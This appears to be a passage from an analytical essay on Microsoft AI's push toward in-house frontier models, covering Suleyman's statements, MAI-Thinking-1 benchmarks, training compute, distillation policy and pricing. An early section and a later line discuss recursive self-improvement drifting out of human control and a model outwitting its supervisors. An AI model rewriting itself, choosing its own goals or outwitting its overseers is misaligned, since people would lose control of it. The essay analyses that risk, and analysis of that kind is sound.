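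On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told Axios that future performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which then helps build the next. "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should," he said. A month later he told Bloomberg that an AI system's ability to improve its own code was one of three capabilities that raise the level of risk.

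These statements conflict less than they appear to. Suleyman told Bloomberg he wanted caution, audits, government involvement and openness about how close developers were to self-improvement, but he did not say they should avoid it. An AI system can propose experiments, write training code and generate data while researchers decide which changes to adopt. That would be a weak form of RSI that leaves people in control, whereas people would not control a system that rewrote itself and chose its own goals.

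The weak form can gradually turn into the strong one. As the system makes more and better proposals, researchers have less time to examine each one and are less able to judge it. Every round also produces a new system whose safety they must establish again. Competition encourages the same shift because, as Suleyman admits in his essay, developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely.

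Suleyman sounded more worried a year later. In *Really, really nervous*, Abhijith M B (2026) reported in November 2026 that Suleyman considered AI improving AI a dangerous capability, and objected that Microsoft had not slowed down. The objection has some force, though Suleyman had told Axios "We are accelerationists," and his position had always been to proceed under constraints.

#### Critics and defenders

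Goldman and Kahn called the industry's talk of superintelligence "better marketing than science", since no such system existed and researchers disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. Other critics take the prospect seriously but disagree about how to respond. Albergotti cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose manifesto argues that slowing AI down causes deaths, and hundreds of prominent people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had called for a ban on superintelligence the month before. Suleyman's plan is too cautious for the firm, and the ban's supporters object that it still aims to build superintelligence.

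Albergotti himself defends the idea on commercial grounds. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which he thinks would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". Unpredictable models need expensive customisation and human supervision, which has slowed their adoption. A model that trades some capability for predictability could therefore be worth more to Microsoft's customers. He adds that this is hard to achieve, because unpredictability is part of what makes the models powerful.

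The commercial argument is persuasive for office software, but it does much less to show that anyone could control a superintelligence. A model that always fills in spreadsheets correctly may still be unsafe once it can outwit the people supervising it. The argument also gives Microsoft a reason to stay behind the frontier that doesn't depend on the contract or the cost of training. If customers prefer reliability, and making a model more reliable makes it less capable, the best model for Microsoft to sell may not be the most capable one.

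### Self-sufficiency in 2026

When Microsoft reorganised its AI work in March 2026, Suleyman gave up daily leadership of Copilot to concentrate on models. Jacob Andreou, who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI, took over the Copilot experience for consumers and businesses. Andreou still reported informally to Suleyman, who kept a seat on the Copilot leadership team. In their memos, published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman both presented the change as long planned. Suleyman wrote that, now that its plans for computing power were settled, Microsoft had "everything we need to build truly SOTA [state-of-the-art] models".

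Outsiders were less sure. Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses* called Suleyman's move "a demotion of sorts", but also concluded that Microsoft meant to reduce and then end its reliance on OpenAI. *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026) linked the move to weak sales, since only about 3% of Microsoft 365's business subscribers were paying for Copilot. Those sales better explain why Nadella wanted a single Copilot organisation than why Suleyman was moved, because Suleyman had run the consumer side. The Decoder saw a change of mind among Microsoft's leadership, since Nadella had once called AI models a commodity.

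Nadella's memo described a more modest aim than the word "superintelligence" suggests. He wanted better test results, lower running costs and progress at the frontier "when it comes to meeting enterprise needs". Suleyman similarly told The Verge, in an interview quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft's new 'superintelligence' game plan is all about business*, that superintelligence is really about whether models can deliver "product value" for the millions of enterprises that depend on Microsoft. A model could do that without outperforming all humans at anything or being the best in the world.

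By August 2026, the Superintelligence team's leader was Ali Farhadi, who had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. In an interview in *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), he described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission in which Microsoft would build its own frontier models and tune them for specific industries.

Permission to build frontier models, self-sufficiency and leadership are separate matters. Microsoft has had permission since October 2025, but that did not give it the ability to build them. Self-sufficiency requires models good enough to replace a supplier's. Microsoft was not yet self-sufficient in June 2026, when Suleyman told Decoder that OpenAI's models were "powering the majority of what we do". Leadership would mean releasing the world's best model before anyone else, which self-sufficiency does not require.

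Suleyman's economic case in the same interview was mostly about self-sufficiency. He said that Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was 30% cheaper than Nvidia's GB200 in Microsoft's data centres, and that designing a model together with the chip also gave 1.4 times as much work per watt. Microsoft can make such savings even with a model that is several months behind the best, but it cannot make them as easily with models that another company designs.

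There is less evidence that Microsoft intends to lead, and it is less consistent. In June Suleyman was relieved to be "pursuing the absolute frontier over the next few years". *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026 that Microsoft was two or perhaps three months behind the frontier, and that this was deliberate because leading costs so much. He had made the same argument in April 2025, with a slightly longer lag, when the contract still forbade him to lead. Calling the lag deliberate implies that Microsoft could close it by spending more, but the company's declared aims cannot show whether that is true.

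## How far Microsoft's own models trail the frontier

MAI-1-preview, the first large language model that Suleyman's division trained from start to finish, appeared on 28 August 2025, two months before the new agreement. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are called active parameters. Their number largely determines how much computation each token requires, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs.

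Microsoft AI trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and designed it to answer consumers' everyday questions, according to the company's *Two in-house models in support of our mission*. Suleyman called the 15,000 chips "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things", as quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft is making "significant investments" in training its own AI models*. He wanted Microsoft to be able to build frontier models "in house of all sizes", but said it should use other companies' models where it needed to.

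The model entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place. LMArena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The ranking measures which answers visitors like, which is useful to the maker of a consumer assistant but is weak evidence of how well a model handles long or difficult work. Because the leading developers each had several models on the list, 13th place does not mean that 12 companies were ahead, and it doesn't show how many months behind the model was.

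### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft released a much stronger text model, the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on 2 June 2026. According to its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the model has roughly 1 trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active. Each expert layer uses 8 of its 512 experts for each token. Microsoft pretrained the model to predict text using 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them computer code, on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips.

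The usual rule for training compute gives

6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier, and slightly more than its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Training on another 3.55 trillion tokens of selected text after the main run would raise the total to about 7.0 × 10²⁴. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked.

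Money probably did not determine the model's size. Microsoft lost 51 hours of the pretraining run to failures and slowdowns, about 10% of the total, which implies the run took three weeks. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, it would have cost about $13 million. Microsoft may have had few chips to spare, but it also chose a compact model that it could run cheaply for many users. Its researchers estimated that training compute is used most efficiently at around 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, and they used about 860. At 150 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with 84 billion active parameters on 12.6 trillion tokens. That model should have been somewhat more capable, but it would have needed more than twice as much computing for every word it produced.

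The old contract does not explain that preference. Suleyman told Semafor just before the release that "we got here in six months", which implies that Microsoft did most of the work after October 2025.

### Four months behind, or ten

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks a model to fix a fault or add a feature in a real software project, then runs the project's tests on the result. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026*, so the lag on this test was about four months, within the three to six months Suleyman had recommended in April 2025.

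The technical report also gives results for SWE-Bench Verified, an older set of software tasks; Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| Test (% correct) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
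| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | — |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 80.8 | — | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 46.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.8 | — | — | 93.1 |

Microsoft took its rivals' scores from their own publications, so small differences may come from how each company ran the test. The gap on Terminal-Bench is too large to explain that way. Microsoft says it had not trained the model on this kind of task, which is a reasonable explanation, but the model is still weaker for developers who want an agent to work in a terminal.

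Comparing against Opus 4.6 also makes the lag look shorter, because Opus 4.6 was not the first model to reach that level. OpenAI had reported 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which makes the lag nearly six months. On SWE-Bench Verified the lag was about ten months, since OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025. A company that picks its best result from several tests will therefore understate its lag, even if every score is accurate. On SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025 that trailed the best closed models.

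Customers also had stronger models to choose from in June. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both scored about five points higher than MAI-Thinking-1 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic had already announced Opus 4.8, according to Leodex's *Microsoft unveils seven AI models, claims wins over Claude and Google*. Kimi K2.6 comes from a family of models about the same size as MAI-Thinking-1, so Microsoft's decision to build a compact model does not explain the whole gap.

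Microsoft's blind comparison tested more ordinary work. Raters from the data company Surge AI judged pairs of answers to 1,276 tasks in English, some taken from Copilot's logs. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%, with 6% tied. The advantage came from conciseness and style. On accuracy, completeness and following instructions, the two were equal within the margin of error. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%, a result that Microsoft included in the technical report but left out of the announcement.

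These results suit the products Microsoft sells. The tasks were mostly giving advice, writing, summarizing and answering questions, and excluded any that needed outside tools or a coding environment. MAI-Thinking-1 came close on these tasks to a model released four months earlier, as the off-frontier argument would predict. It trailed by more in science and in agentic coding, which requires a model to carry out many steps by itself.

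Reviewers reached similar conclusions. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft Build 2026 recap, from Windows to Copilot, all AI* said that neither MAI-Thinking-1 nor the small coding model released with it was a frontier model. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* found MAI-Thinking-1 strongest in mathematics and noted that nobody outside Microsoft had yet published an evaluation of it. Microsoft had opened the model only to selected customers, in a private preview.

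### The cost of refusing to distil

Distillation could have saved Microsoft some of this work by supplying worked solutions from a stronger model. Without them, Microsoft's model has to find working approaches itself. It attempts each problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This takes a lot of computing power because most early attempts at a hard problem fail. In Microsoft's largest job of this kind, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated attempts, and the other 768 trained the model.

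Suleyman refuses to let Microsoft use distillation, a shortcut that Semafor says lets Chinese companies such as DeepSeek produce free versions of American models. The policy is fairly new. Microsoft had distilled OpenAI's models to make its Phi family, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, and its MAI-DS-R1 was a modified DeepSeek model.

By refusing to distil, Microsoft gives up one of the largest savings available to a follower. This weakens the first premise of the off-frontier argument, that matching a capability later costs much less. Microsoft can still save money by using published research, which anyone can do without imitating another model's answers. It copied the pattern of its attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, from Google's Gemma 3. It took a method of compressing the data sent to the experts from Nvidia, and the system for splitting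 text into tokens from OpenAI.

Microsoft argues that a model trained to imitate a teacher model inherits the teacher's design choices, adapts poorly to new situations, and is harder to steer than a model trained without one. It also says it can account for the data that shaped its model, because it excluded AI-generated text from pretraining as far as it could.

The claim about data is the more convincing of the two, though knowing where text came from doesn't give Microsoft permission to use it. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* points out that Microsoft still drew heavily on the web, including 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, an archive that grants no rights to the material it stores. The claim about steering is harder to judge because Microsoft's announcement doesn't compare the model with a distilled version of itself, which would be the obvious test.

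The policy may have hurt Microsoft's models most in the later stages of training, where a stronger model's worked solutions would have helped most. The technical report compares how well base models, which have finished pretraining but not yet learned to follow instructions, predict unfamiliar text. Microsoft's base model did better than Moonshot's Kimi-K2 on all four sets of text and slightly worse than the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the finished MAI-Thinking-1 trailed Kimi K2.6 on every test for which the report gives both scores. This is consistent with Microsoft losing ground in those later stages, though the comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had trained its later models further.

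The policy against distillation also suggests that Microsoft may hope to lead, since a leading company eventually has no stronger model to learn from. A company content to stay four months behind would always have one, so it would have little technical reason to avoid distillation. A desire for self-sufficiency would also explain the policy, as would the legal uncertainty about training on OpenAI's outputs.

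### Competing on price

After June, Microsoft talked less about matching the best models and more about doing particular jobs at lower cost. In July, Suleyman (2026) argued in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that companies should choose how much performance to buy at what cost. "In most cases, frontier generalist models aren't necessary for every task," he wrote. Microsoft had trained its small coding model further in a simulated version of Excel until it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common spreadsheet tasks. The model could run on A100 or H100 chips, which left the newest chips free for other work. In PowerPoint, Microsoft's image model cut computing costs by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's.

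His most impressive example still depended on OpenAI. Microsoft's security system, MDASH, came first on a test called CyberGym, 12 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. Microsoft's own model was designed to handle up to 90% of the tasks, and the system sent the hardest to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

As a rough illustration, if the small model in such a system costs a twentieth as much per task as the supplier's large one, giving it 90% of the work cuts the bill to 14.5% of the original. About 70% of that smaller bill still pays for the large model. Microsoft saves a lot of money but still depends on someone else for the most difficult work. Suleyman says every model in a system should be replaceable. That protects Microsoft if it loses any one supplier, but it still needs a supplier with a frontier model.

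A lead on price can be as temporary as a lead on capability. In June, GitHub listed Microsoft's coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to TensorFeed's *MAI-Code-1-Flash*. CentrumXP reports that cheap, capable models such as China's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna soon overshadowed it. Microsoft responded in August with an update advertised as "Better, faster, at a quarter of the cost".

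#### MAI Code 2

Microsoft announced seven more models on 17 November 2026, including MAI Code 2, the most capable coding model of the seven. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned service for software developers, recommends it for deep debugging and for changes that span many files, whereas the earlier models were for lighter work. Microsoft AI claims in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) that MAI Code 2 achieves 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price, and 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price.

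The comparison with Sol is more informative for a customer who cares about cost. If both claims are right, Opus 5.5 scores only about 2% higher than Sol. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) gives the average cost per task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. Opus therefore costs about eight times as much as Sol for nearly the same result, and MAI Code 2 costs only about 5% as much as Opus mostly because Anthropic's price is high.

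The discount may also be temporary. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* reports that Microsoft calculated the costs at a promotional price, half the normal one, although 吴 mentions the promotion only for the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash. If the promotion applies to both models, MAI Code 2 would normally cost about $0.62 per task. That is still only 10% of Opus 5.5's cost, but 81% of Sol's.

The performance figures average four coding tests, which can hide a weak result on one of them. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's sceptical assessment, warns of a "cliff" on one of the four, SWE-Atlas. TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2. It also reports that Microsoft has not yet tuned the model for fundamental scientific research or for very long tasks that an agent carries out alone. A few months' lag matters most in those areas, and a score of 96% on everyday coding does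 not measure them.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) presents both models as tools for "everyday enterprise coding tasks", a more modest description than one would expect from the percentages.

### Whether Microsoft can catch up

In June, Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft would close the gap, answering critics who thought Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were too far ahead. "We have the resources to make sure that we do catch up," he said. He described Microsoft's models as "neck and neck" with the best models from a few months earlier, which meant they were a few months behind. He also wanted Microsoft to be the cheapest company at the frontier, using models and chips designed together.

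Suleyman said that catching up will take far more compute. "Intelligence is now a function of compute," he said in the keynote published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), and he expected the compute applied to frontier models to grow a thousandfold within a few years. MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining run was small by that standard.

Microsoft took a larger step in October with a new base model, MAI-Base-2, which completed pretraining in 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. That is about 3.5 times its predecessor's chip-hours. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for the predecessor, the run took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Microsoft was scaling up quickly, but it probably still used less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-5, which was released more than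 a year earlier.

Better training methods can make up for less compute. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Suleyman had told staff about a model that beat OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. The article appeared the day after Microsoft published its account of MAI-Base-2, which suggests that he meant that model or one built on it. If he was right, Microsoft had become very efficient at training, but outsiders can't verify this until they have a finished model to test.

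By mid-November, Microsoft had not released a general reasoning model newer than MAI-Thinking-1. Its website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its general reasoning model when it announced the seven new models. Opus 4.6 was by then more than nine months old, so even on the test where it did best, MAI-Thinking-1 was well outside the three-to-six-month range. Suleyman's December estimate of a two- or three-month lag could still be right for coding models or for an unreleased model, but MAI-Thinking-1 does not support it.

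Analysts' doubts were partly about Microsoft's products. Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS said he did not think Copilot had "reached a penetration rate to satisfy Wall Street". A better model would not necessarily fix that. Constellation Research agreed in *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* that Microsoft was playing catch-up on models, but considered its approach well timed. The two views are compatible, because customers may want cheap, adequate models whether or not Microsoft builds the best one.

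Suleyman told Semafor that real-world adoption and benchmark performance go together, at least for the top laboratories. Microsoft had begun to cut off some employees' access to Anthropic's Claude Code so they would use GitHub Copilot instead, partly to save money and partly to learn from how they used it. Some resented losing Claude Code.
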